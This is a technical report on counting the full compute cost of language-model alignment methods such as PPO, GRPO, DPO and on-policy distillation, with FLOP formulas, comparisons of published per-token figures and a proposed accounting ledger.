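# Counting the full compute cost of alignment methods that use other models

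## The methods and the models they depend on

Aligning a language model means training it further, after it has learned to predict text, so that its responses follow instructions, keep to safety rules or solve problems correctly. The model being trained is called the policy. Most alignment methods also need auxiliary models, which score the policy's responses or supply the text it learns from. Running these auxiliary models also takes compute, and published comparisons between methods differ in how much of that compute they include.

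Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model can greatly understate a method's total compute. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce AI Research trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model reached 33.9% accuracy on held-out competition problems after 10.1 EFLOP of training. (One EFLOP is 10^18 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.) They then used distillation, training a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the trained one, which served as its teacher. The copy matched the teacher after 0.2 EFLOP, about 50 times less. But training the teacher took 10.1 EFLOP, so the whole process takes 10.3 EFLOP from the original model to reach the result that GRPO alone reached with 10.1. Liu and colleagues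 note that the 50-fold figure counts only the distillation.

### How the methods work

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Someone collects prompts with good responses, and the policy trains to predict each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training loop contains only the policy. Auxiliary models are used earlier, if at all, to write the responses. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that model-written responses have largely replaced human-written ones in this kind of data.

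Reinforcement learning works on the policy's own attempts. The policy generates a response (a rollout), the response gets a score, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and a language model learns from their choices to put a single number on any response. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs four models at once, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, lay out:

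- The policy generates the rollouts and learns from them.
- The reward model reads each finished rollout once and scores it. Its parameters stay fixed.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It computes how probable each token was for the old policy, and training penalises the new policy for drifting too far from those probabilities.
- The value model predicts, at every token, how much reward the rollout will end up earning. The gap between the actual reward and this prediction is the advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the update for that token.

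PPO has to train the value model alongside the policy because the expected reward for a partial response changes as the policy changes. The value model is usually a large language model too, so PPO trains two large networks instead of the one that supervised fine-tuning trains.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Suppose one of four responses to a mathematics problem is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that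 prompt. Dropping the value model saves compute, but Lambert notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because a response can only be judged against the others in its group, and those samples also use compute. The rewards can come from a reward model, but in mathematics and programming they often come from an ordinary program that checks the answer or runs tests. The GRPO run at Salesforce used such a program and turned off the reference model, so it used no auxiliary models.

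Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt, so it needs no rollouts during training. The policy and the reference model both compute the probability of each response, and the update widens the policy's margin in favour of the better response, relative to the reference model's margin. Training doesn't need a separate reward model because the best policy under the usual objective (reward minus a penalty for drift) determines the reward, up to a term that cancels within each pair. The pairs never change, so a team can run the reference model over them once and store the results, as Lambert explains.

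DPO trains on preference pairs, which have to be produced beforehand. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that did most to popularise DPO, a strong model rated the responses of other models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the better responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Besta and colleagues describe DPO as computationally lightweight, which is true of the training loop. In their table of operations, they put a dash under generation for DPO and note that generation happens before training begins.

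In distillation, a student learns to imitate a teacher, typically a larger or better-trained model. This is usually done by supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. OpenThoughts-3, for example, pairs reasoning problems with responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Some versions instead train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a known weakness of learning from teacher-written text. The student is trained only on situations that the teacher gets into. If it later makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it hasn't been trained on how to continue, and the errors build up.

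On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student do the writing. The teacher reads each rollout and computes how probable it finds every token, given the tokens before it. In the simplest version the learning signal for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(student),

so a token becomes more probable if the teacher rates it above the student's own estimate, and less probable if the teacher rates it below. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess coach who grades every move, whereas a player learning by reinforcement learning hears only who won. The teacher generates no text and needs just one pass over each rollout. It does need that pass for every rollout, though, for as long as training lasts. The method requires no reward model and no value model. Nor does the teacher have to be bigger than the student: at Salesforce the two were the same size, and in self-distillation one model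 plays both parts, with a hint in its prompt when it acts as teacher.

The last group of methods uses models in place of human graders and writers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge (a general language model with grading instructions) picks the better of two responses, and a reward model is then trained on its choices. A direct variant skips the reward model and has the judge score rollouts instead. The judge may be the same model in both cases, but in the direct variant it runs throughout training. In some recent pipelines, a model also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, which the judge then applies.

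AI-edited text goes back at least to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle from a written list, and revises it. It can repeat this with further principles. Lambert explains that only the final revision goes into the fine-tuning data, so a single training example may require several drafts and critiques. Other pipelines use a separate critique model or a separate editor.

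The literature uses "critic" for two unrelated things. In reinforcement learning, the critic is PPO's value model, and Besta and colleagues use the word in that sense throughout. But Lambert also applies "critic models" to systems such as Shepherd and CritiqueLLM, which write criticism in ordinary language. This report uses "value model" for the first and "critique model" for the second, because their costs are very different. A value model produces one number per token for existing text and is trained inside the training loop, whereas a critique model has to generate new text and is usually frozen.

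### Forward passes, backward passes and the 2N and 6N rule

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. In a forward pass, which runs a token through the layers once, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token. This holds whether the model is reading, scoring or generating text, although generation takes longer because the model has to produce tokens one at a time.

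Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer requires two calculations of the same size as its forward one, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code generation, explains in its appendix. One calculation gives the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the other gives the gradient for its inputs, which is used to compute the gradients of earlier layers. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOPs per token, and a complete training step takes 6N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* reaches the same total by working through a single matrix multiplication. For Salesforce's 4-billion-parameter model, a forward pass takes 8 billion FLOPs per token and a training step takes 24 billion.

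The 2N rule is an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source for it, leaves out the embedding parameters and the attention compute that grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, this attention compute equals the 2N term when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width. For a width of 4,096 this is roughly 49,000 tokens, so the omission hardly matters for a short chat response but could matter a good deal for a very long chain of reasoning. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N should include only the parameters that a token uses.

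A frozen auxiliary model makes only forward passes, so it uses a third of the compute per token that training a model of the same size would. If the frozen model is much larger than the model being trained, it can easily use more compute. Some of the Salesforce runs paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with a teacher of 32 billion. One forward pass by that teacher takes 64 billion FLOPs per token, against about 10 billion for a training step on the student. People tend to think of frozen models as needing little compute, probably because they use less than training does at the same size.

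### Loop, data and build cost

The full compute cost of an aligned model is the sum of three parts. Loop cost is all the compute spent while the policy trains, including passes by auxiliary models. Data cost is the compute spent beforehand on generating, grading, editing and filtering the training data. Build cost is the compute that trained the auxiliary models. In the Salesforce case, the distillation had a loop cost of 0.2 EFLOP and a build cost of 10.1 EFLOP.

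| Method | Auxiliary models in the loop | Main data cost | Main build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | Writing responses, if a model wrote them | The model that wrote them |
| PPO | Reward, reference and value models | Preparing prompts | Reward model |
| GRPO | Reward model or judge, unless a program checks answers; often a reference model | Preparing prompts | Reward model, if there is one |
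| DPO | Reference model | Writing and grading pairs | Models that wrote and graded the pairs |
| Distillation from teacher-written text | None | The teacher's writing | Teacher |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher | Preparing prompts | Teacher |
| Fine-tuning on AI-edited text | None | Drafts, critiques and revisions | Critique model and editor |

An example with invented numbers shows how the headings work. Suppose a team uses DPO to align a policy of 1 billion parameters on preference pairs whose responses total 10 million tokens. The example omits the prompts to keep the arithmetic short.

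In the DPO run, a policy with N = 1 billion parameters trains on 10 million tokens at 6N FLOPs per token, which takes 0.06 EFLOP. A reference model of the same size reads the same tokens at 2N FLOPs each, adding 0.02 EFLOP and bringing the run to 0.08. Before the run, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the responses and a judge of the same size read them, using 0.14 EFLOP each, or 0.28 together. Fine-tuning the judge beforehand on 2 million tokens of grading examples took another 0.084 EFLOP. The total is 0.444 EFLOP, so a paper that reported only the DPO run would include 18% of the compute.

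Even this build total conveniently leaves out pretraining. Both 7-billion-parameter models were already pretrained, and each trillion tokens of pretraining at that size takes 42,000 EFLOP, nearly 100,000 times everything else in the example combined. Attributing all of that to one small DPO run would be unreasonable, since many other people use the same models. Leaving out the Salesforce teacher is much harder to justify, because a single 10.1 EFLOP run produced it from the same model it later taught.

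## Listing the passes and adding them up

A method's loop cost depends on how many times each model processes each token. Calculating it means listing every pass that every model makes during training, then applying the 2N rule to forward passes and the 6N rule to training steps, where N is the size of the model making the pass. Adding these up gives the compute per token, and multiplying that by the number of tokens gives the loop cost. The arithmetic is easy, so most mistakes are in the list, where somebody leaves out a pass or counts one when the software ran two.

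### GRPO

In GRPO the policy processes every response token three times. It first generates the token, which takes 2N FLOPs. Each new token depends on all the earlier text, but generation software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache), so each token goes through the layers only once during generation. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a paper on distillation, points out that generation with this cache takes about as many FLOPs as reading.

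The policy then reads the finished response and computes each token's log-probability, which adds another 2N. The update uses these values to compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and to limit the change. The generation software has already computed its own probabilities, but it is usually separate from the training software and rounds numbers differently, so training frameworks often compute them again.

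The update itself is an ordinary training step, at 6N. The total is

2N + 2N + 6N = 10N,

which is the figure Liu and colleagues use. If the run also penalises drift from a reference model, that model has to read every response too, and the total becomes 12N. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, this means 40 or 48 billion FLOPs per token.

A run can skip the recomputation if it makes only one update on each batch of rollouts. The policy at the start of the update is still the one that generated the batch, so the update's own forward pass gives the right probabilities. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) leaves out the 2N for this reason, and gives a second total for code that runs the separate pass anyway. Liu and colleagues also used each batch only once, but they counted the recomputation. The right coefficient therefore depends on what the code ran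 as well as on the algorithm. Runs that reuse a batch need the old probabilities, and each further pass over the batch takes another 6N. With four passes, GRPO without a reference model takes 2N + 2N + 24N = 28N per generated token.

### PPO

PPO adds a reward model and a value model to the list, and normally uses a reference model as well. The reward model reads each response once, at 2 FLOPs per parameter. The value model reads it once to predict the rewards and then trains on it, at 2 + 6 = 8 FLOPs per parameter. If R is the size of the reward model and V the size of the value model, the cost per token is

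12N + 2R + 8V.

When both are as large as the policy, this comes to 22N, more than twice the compute of GRPO without a reference model. Besta and colleagues' list of passes for PPO adds up to 20N because it leaves out recomputing the log-probabilities.

Shrinking the reward model to a tenth of the policy's size cuts its share from 2N to 0.2N and the total from 22N to 20.2N, a saving of only 8%. Shrinking the value model by the same factor would save four times as much, because the value model is trained as well as used for scoring. A reward model ten times the policy's size takes 20N by itself and raises the total to 40N.

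### DPO

In DPO, the policy's forward pass on a response takes 2N, the reference model's forward pass takes 2N, and the policy's backward pass takes 4N, for a total of 8N. The policy's forward pass counts only once because it supplies both the log-probabilities and the starting point for the backward pass. Besta and colleagues list a policy forward pass under both assessment and training in their table of operations, so the rows add up to 10N. The formula in their summary includes it once and gives 8N.

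The 8N rate applies to every token of both responses in a pair, so a pair with 500 tokens in each response takes 8,000N. GRPO with eight 500-token responses to one prompt takes 40,000N at 10N per token. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since the rates per token are close.

Some variants of DPO, such as SimPO, need no reference model, which reduces the compute to 6N. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a web-browsing model with both methods and calculated the compute from token counts. The totals work out to about 0.37 PFLOP (10^15 FLOPs) per update with DPO and 0.29 with SimPO, a ratio of 1.28. Counting passes gives a predicted ratio of 8/6, or 1.33, for equal numbers of tokens.

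### On-policy distillation

The student in on-policy distillation makes the same three passes as a policy in GRPO. It generates the rollout, recomputes its log-probabilities and trains, for 10 FLOPs per parameter. The teacher adds one forward pass. With S for the student's size and T for the teacher's, the cost per token is

10S + 2T.

Dividing the total by GRPO's 10S gives 1 + T/(5S), so a teacher five times the student's size doubles the compute. For a 4-billion-parameter student, GRPO takes 40 billion FLOPs per token. An 8-billion-parameter teacher adds 16 billion, bringing the total to 56 billion, or 1.4 times GRPO's compute. A 32-billion-parameter teacher adds 64 billion, bringing it to 104 billion, or 2.6 times GRPO's compute. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the same 32-billion-parameter teacher raises the total to 4.8 times GRPO's compute, and the teacher, whose parameters never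 change, uses 79% of it.

### Why papers give different figures for GRPO

Published papers estimate GRPO's compute at 8N, 10N or 12N FLOPs per token. Most start from the same 2N and 6N rules but differ in which passes they list.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses 8N for GRPO, the sum of a forward pass by the policy (2N), a forward pass by the reference model (2N) and a backward pass by the policy (4N). This counts the policy's forward pass only once, although GRPO needs one to generate the response and another for the update. The paper's figure for PPO, 14N, adds one forward and one backward pass by the value model. It is lower than the 22N above because it leaves out the separate generation pass, the recomputation, the reward model and one of the value model's two forward passes.

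Gan and Isola needed these figures to compare GRPO with methods that test random changes to a model's weights. Those methods never run a backward pass, so they take only 2N per token. Papers on evolution strategies, a related family of methods, have used the same accounting. An evolution strategy tests many randomly altered copies of a model and moves the weights towards the copies that score well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Gan and Isola's 8N figure to give both methods equal budgets, matching 32 altered copies at 2N with eight GRPO responses at 8N. If GRPO takes 10N, it had 25% more compute than the evolution strategy, and at 12N it had 50% more. The undercount favours GRPO, so it can't explain any advantage the paper reports for evolution strategies.

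*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the same formula and reports that its main evolution strategy took about 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO. The ratio falls to 3.0 at 10N and 2.5 at 12N.

The choice of coefficient can decide whether one method appears to use more compute than another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares an evolution strategy that generated 90,000 responses with a GRPO run that generated 19,200. At 10N per token, GRPO still used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOPs. At 8N the two would be about equal, and at 12N GRPO would use roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many.

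An 8N figure can also be correct. *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) counts 2N for generation and 6N for the update, which covers every pass in a run with no reference model and no recomputation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10N with a reference model and 8N without one. So one paper may report 8N because it left out generation, and another because it had no reference model to count.

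The 12N figure also has two origins. It is the full total for GRPO with recomputation and a reference model. But *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists generation, the reference model and the update, which total 10N, and then adds 2N as a cautious allowance for software overhead. Some of the overheads it names, such as normalising the advantages, involve very little arithmetic. The allowance happens to equal the compute needed for recomputation, which the paper doesn't list.

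The choice slightly affects the main result of Sudalairaj and colleagues. Their method generates eight responses to every problem before training, to find which problems are worth training on. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 1.6 EFLOP and training took 7.3 EFLOP. The standard run took 22.3 EFLOP, 2.5 times as much as the two combined. Dropping the reference model, and so counting 8N, would reduce this advantage, not increase it as they write. Both training figures would shrink by a third while the 1.6 EFLOP for generating responses stayed the same, so the ratio would fall to 2.3.

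| Work | Generation | Recomputed log-probabilities | Reference model | Update | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Isola | – | – | 2N | 6N | 8N |
| *From Rollouts to Recipes* | 2N | – | – | 6N | 8N |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 2N | – | 2N | 6N | 10N |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 2N | – | 2N | 6N | 10N |
| Liu and colleagues | 2N | 2N | – | 6N | 10N |
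| Sudalairaj and colleagues | 2N | – | 2N | 6N | 12N, including 2N for overhead |

Figures for distillation vary in the same way. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts 6 FLOPs per student parameter and 2 per teacher parameter. The paper describes this as a slight overestimate because its student is a diffusion model, which can process more than one token per step. But the formula also omits the compute for generating rollouts, which lowers the estimate. For an ordinary 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, omitting generation and recomputation would give 40 billion FLOPs per token instead of 56 billion.

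### Corrections to the simple sum

Liu and colleagues count only the tokens that the student generates, but the models also have to read the prompts. *PowerOPD* (2026), another distillation paper, counts both. Its average prompt has 128 tokens and its responses have 1,024, so including the prompts adds 12.5% to the token count. The increase can be far larger when prompts are longer, as in one of Liu and colleagues' training sets, where five worked examples precede every question.

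Leaving out the prompts understates the compute every method uses and exaggerates the relative differences between methods whose responses differ in length. Suppose the prompts have 1,000 tokens and two methods produce responses of 500 and 1,000 tokens. The second method appears to use twice as much compute if one counts only the responses, but a third more if one also counts the prompts. Generation software can often process a prompt once and reuse the result for a group of responses, in which case the generation row should include the prompt only once per group. The scoring and training passes usually process the prompt again for each response.

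**Growing responses.** The number of tokens can change greatly during training, and it often matters more than the coefficient. When Liu and colleagues trained students with outside teachers, the responses grew to the maximum length. Their standard settings use 512 rollouts per step, with a limit of 7,168 tokens each. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, a GRPO step with responses averaging 1,000 tokens takes about 0.02 EFLOP. A distillation step with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and every response at the limit takes about 0.21 EFLOP, ten times as much. The teacher accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the longer responses for a factor of 7.

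This makes it risky to estimate a run's compute from its first few steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The first 10 steps took 8.2 EFLOP, or 0.82 each, and the whole run of 60 steps took 57 EFLOP, so the later steps averaged 0.98. The models and batch size stayed the same, so longer responses are the likely reason. They also tried stopping each rollout early. Raising the token limit eightfold, from 256 to 2,048, increased the training compute only fivefold, from 0.94 to 4.7 EFLOP, presumably because some of the compute, such as that used to read the prompts, doesn't depend on the limit.

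**Attention over long texts.** A formula that Besta and colleagues give adds back the attention compute that the 2N rule omits. In it, a forward pass takes about 2L(12d² + nd) FLOPs per token. Here L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, n is the length of the prompt and response together, and the feed-forward layers have the usual four times the width. The 12d² term corresponds to the 2N rule, so the correction is to multiply by

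1 + n/(12d).

For a width of 4,096, this adds 16% at 8,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000. The backward pass grows in the same proportion, so the factor applies to the whole 10N or 12N. A method with longer responses therefore processes more tokens and uses more compute on each one. At this width, a 32,000-token response takes 2.5 times as much compute as a 16,000-token one. The factor is smaller for wider models, so a large teacher's share of the total falls somewhat as responses get longer.

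**Active parameters.** *NITP* (2026), a paper on pretraining, shows how to count the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. The count includes the attention layers, the experts that the token activates and the output layer. It excludes the input embeddings, because looking them up takes no arithmetic. Counting total parameters instead causes the most serious errors when the auxiliary model is large. For example, if a 4-billion-parameter student uses a teacher with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, the teacher raises the compute per token to 1.5 times that of GRPO. Using the teacher's total parameters would give 6 times.

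The last layer of a language model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and in small models this takes a noticeable share of the compute. For the student in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, a forward pass takes 0.76 billion FLOPs per token without that layer and 1.08 billion with it. Reward and value models output a single number instead, so one built from the same network as a small policy uses less compute per token than the policy.

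*PowerOPD* estimates that scoring only the token the student wrote, instead of comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary, reduces the FLOPs of a distillation update by 13.9%. The estimate assumes the output layer takes almost no compute when only one probability is needed. But the model has to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary to normalise a single probability, so the real saving is probably smaller.

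**Cached reference log-probabilities.** Storing the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand reduces the compute in DPO's training loop from 8N to 6N per token. The reference model still has to process the data once, so 2N moves from the loop to data preparation. With one pass through the data, the total stays at 8N. With three passes, it falls from 24N to 20N. A paper that reports 6N without mentioning the stored values leaves out a modest amount of compute.

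The same trick works for distillation from text that the teacher wrote. The teacher computes its probabilities as it writes, so a team that saves them doesn't need to run the teacher again. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* puts the compute for an on-policy update at about 3.6 times that for an update with saved teacher outputs, for 128-token responses and a teacher with 4 billion parameters. On-policy distillation, GRPO and PPO can't reuse saved outputs this way, because the text is new at every step.

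### A ledger to fill in

The table below has a row for each pass. Every row needs its own token count, because methods often generate more text than they train on. *From Rollouts to Recipes* describes a method that generates eight responses to every prompt but makes a GRPO update for only 31% of the prompts. Including smaller updates for some of the other prompts, the method uses 34.7 units of compute, compared with 64 for ordinary GRPO. Multiplying all the generated tokens by a single coefficient would miss that reduction.

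The token column should also include the number of responses per prompt. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-training method in which the model generates a response and then trains on it directly, without any reward. Those two passes add up to 8N per token, a fifth less than GRPO's 10N. But the method usually generates one response per prompt, while the GRPO runs it was compared with generated eight, so for responses of equal length it uses a tenth of GRPO's compute per prompt.

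Each row is the FLOPs per parameter times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, including prompt tokens. Update rows have one more factor, the number of times training goes over the same data. A pass that did not happen still gets a row, with a zero, so readers know the model wasn't left out by mistake.

| Pass | Where it occurs | FLOPs per parameter per token | Active parameters | Tokens | Total FLOPs |
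|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop cost** | | | | | |
| Policy generates rollouts | PPO, GRPO, on-policy distillation | 2 | | | |
| Policy recomputes log-probabilities | PPO, GRPO, on-policy distillation, if the code does so | 2 | | | |
| Policy update | All methods | 6 | | | |
| Reference model reads responses | PPO, DPO, some GRPO runs | 2 | | | |
| Reward model reads responses | PPO, some GRPO runs | 2 | | | |
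| Value model predicts rewards | PPO | 2 | | | |
| Value model update | PPO | 6 | | | |
| Teacher reads rollouts | On-policy distillation | 2 | | | |
| Judge reads responses and writes verdicts | Reinforcement learning with a judge | 2 | | | |
| **Data cost** | | | | | |
| Models write, grade or edit training data | DPO, supervised fine-tuning, distillation from teacher-written text | 2 | | | |
| Reference model or teacher stores log-probabilities | DPO or distillation with a cache | 2 | | | |
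| **Build cost** | | | | | |
| Training of auxiliary models (use a separate ledger if this involved rollouts) | Any method with an auxiliary model | 6 | | | |
| **Full cost** | | | | | |

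## Deciding which costs belong to the method

A complete ledger shows how much compute each model used, but the reader still has to decide how much of it to count toward the method. All loop cost counts, no matter who owns the model, because every pass in the loop was made for the run. Data cost also counts if the data was produced for the run. Most disagreement is about build cost, particularly whether the total for a method that uses a teacher should include the compute used to train that teacher. The answer depends on who will use the total, because a company that already owns the teacher would need much less compute to apply the method than a university group that would have to train one.

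### What to charge for each model

A sensible default is to count every pass an auxiliary model makes for the run, but to count its training only if someone trained it for this purpose.

| Item | Passes made for the run | Build cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Count | None, because it is a copy of the starting policy |
| Value model | Count, with its updates | Count any training before the loop |
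| Reward model | Count | Usually count, because it has little use outside runs like this one |
| Teacher | Count | Count if someone trained it in order to distil it |
| Judge | Count, including the tokens of its reasoning and verdict | Count only fine-tuning for grading |
| Critique model or editor | Count, including drafts that nobody used | Count only fine-tuning for the task |
| Data generation | Count, or count a share if several runs use the data | Same as for the model that wrote the data |

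Some papers already count the compute for running the teacher model but not for training it. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which trains small models to work out which person or place a name refers to, uses a formula that includes the student's training, the student's generation and the teacher's scoring passes, but not the teacher's training. That omission is reasonable for a general model that anyone can download, but it would understate the compute if a team had trained the teacher specially.

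An editor can also work inside the training loop, as in *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), where the teacher makes small corrections to the student's wrong answers instead of scoring every rollout. The teacher processes each wrong answer twice, once as part of its prompt and once to compute probabilities for the training text. Even so, the paper estimates that the method takes 7.1% fewer FLOPs than plain on-policy distillation at the same response lengths, because the teacher handles only the wrong answers, which become rarer as training goes on. A comparison that left out the teacher's passes would not show this saving.

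When training data comes from another training run, its compute can be counted twice or left out. A teacher trained with GRPO generates many rollouts during training. Teams normally discard these and have the finished teacher generate new text for the student, but *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains the student on the old rollouts instead. A teacher run of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, would leave 102,400 of them. The teacher's build cost already includes generating those rollouts, so adding it to data cost would count it twice. If the comparison leaves out build cost, however, the student's data will appear to have required no compute, and the report should include its source.

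### Why auxiliary models should count

The most direct reason to count a cost is that the result depends on it. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that took about 57 GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for training. Creating its teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours. The student could not have been distilled without that teacher, so reaching its level from the original model took about 1,300 GPU-hours, 23 times the figure for training the student alone. The paper is clear about this and treats training the teacher as a separate cost.

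A newcomer who wants to reproduce the result has to spend the 1,300, unless the teacher's developers have published its weights. In that case, the newcomer can download the teacher and spend only the 57. Releasing a model can therefore greatly reduce the compute everyone else needs for the same method, even though the method hasn't changed. Anyone estimating compute should specify which models they assume people can get.

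Leaving auxiliary models out also makes it easy to hide compute. If a comparison includes only the student's training, a team can improve its score by doing more work beforehand. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) gives the teacher extra reinforcement learning before distillation begins. Its compute chart lists 16.42 GPU-hours for this method, against 18.75 and 36.88 for two alternatives. These figures exclude the teacher's reinforcement learning and the text generated for it, which the paper discloses in an appendix but not in the chart. The method would still use the least total compute only if the preparation that it alone needs took less than 2.33 GPU-hours, its lead over the nearer alternative.

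### Objections and replies

If a teacher already exists, its owner should ignore the compute used to train it when deciding what to train next, because that compute can't be recovered. But most readers of a published comparison don't own the teacher. Even the owner may need to train another one later, because a teacher trained for one base model can be a poor match for the next. The teacher's passes should always be counted, since they use new compute every time.

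If several projects use the same output, such as a calibration or a set of teacher-generated data, each should count a share of the compute that produced it. A paper can make this easy by listing one-off compute separately, so that readers can divide it by the number of runs they plan. *Distill What You Trust* (2026), which distils several teachers into one student, reports 1.3 GPU-hours of calibration, which a team has to do once per set of prompts, separately from 192 GPU-hours for five training runs. *MENTOR* (2025), which teaches small models to use tools, reports about an hour of one-off generation by the teacher separately from the reinforcement learning that follows.

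**"Teachers had teachers."** Many general models learned partly from text that older models wrote, and those learned from older models still. Nobody can follow the chain to its end. A workable rule is to count the models that someone following the recipe would have to train, and to stop at those that would exist anyway. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, built a chain on purpose. A small expert taught a larger model, which taught a larger one again. Anyone who copies that recipe has to pay for every link. (They would also be wasting it: every chain ended up less accurate than a student of the same size that learned directly from the smallest expert.)

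Outsiders can estimate a closed model's compute even when the company doesn't disclose the model's size, as is often the case. They know how many tokens they sent and received, and can work out a range of FLOPs from a range of plausible sizes. Suppose a closed model processed 100 million tokens and probably has between 20 and 200 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, its passes took between 4 and 40 EFLOP. If the student's training took 0.5 EFLOP, even the low estimate is eight times as much, so the closed model dominates anywhere in the range. If the training took 1,000 EFLOP, even the high estimate adds only 4%. Entering zero is certainly wrong. The compute used to build a closed model is harder to bound, but customers rarely have reason to include it, since the company would have trained the model without them.

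If two methods start from the same base model, a comparison can leave out its pretraining, because adding the same compute to both sides doesn't change the difference. A teacher's training cancels in this way only if both methods use the same teacher, so it is consistent to count the teacher's training and leave out pretraining. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that the "hidden" cost of fine-tuning a teacher is common to nearly all distillation methods. That is a reason to count only the difference between the teachers when comparing two distillation methods, but it doesn't apply when comparing distillation with a method that has no teacher. In that paper's test, the new kind of teacher took 12 minutes 10 seconds to train and an ordinary one took 11 minutes 6 seconds. The paper calls this an overhead of 5%, but the times give nearly 10%.

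A paper that leaves out the base model's pretraining can also leave out the pretraining of a general-purpose teacher, because both models would exist anyway. But a small student benefits from some of what the teacher learned during pretraining, so the paper should at least name the teacher and state its size.

### Extra cost, cost from scratch and cost per student

Most of these disputes go away once the comparison specifies whose decision it is meant to inform. Someone who owns the auxiliary models wants the extra cost, which is loop cost plus any new data cost. Someone who has only the base model wants the cost from scratch, which adds the full build cost. A laboratory that plans to train several students wants the cost per student:

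cost per student = loop + data/m + build/k

Here m is the number of runs that share the data, and k is the number that share the auxiliary model. They can differ, as when twenty runs share a reward model but only two share each dataset. Setting both to 1 gives the cost from scratch. As k grows, the build share shrinks towards zero and the result approaches the owner's figure. Bao and colleagues suggest one way to increase k, which is to train a single small expert and use it to teach every size in a model family.

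Excluding data cost, the formula gives 1,300 GPU-hours for the student in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* if the teacher has one student and 306 if it has five. The share of the teacher's compute assigned to each student falls below the student's own 57 GPU-hours only when the teacher has at least 22 students.

The compute that other models use inside the training loop can't be shared across runs. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to process new rollouts in every run, even if every run uses the same teacher. A fixed dataset of preference pairs or teacher-written responses can serve any number of runs, including all the runs of a hyperparameter search. Heavy reuse therefore favours methods that train on fixed data, which is easy to overlook when comparing single runs.

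Shared compute should be divided among actual users. A teacher that others could reuse may never be reused, so a paper that divides by ten hoped-for students should also give the undivided figure. If a team trains ten versions of a student to find good settings and keeps one, each run's share of the compute used to make the data is a tenth, but the team needed all ten training loops to produce the student it kept. Dividing the data compute by ten and then reporting one loop would understate the total. A test proposed for EU law also depends on reuse.

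Sharing leads to a simple break-even calculation. Suppose building an auxiliary model takes 10^21 FLOPs and using it saves 2 × 10^20 FLOPs on each student. The number of students needed to recover the cost is

build cost / saving per student = 10^21 / (2 × 10^20) = 5.

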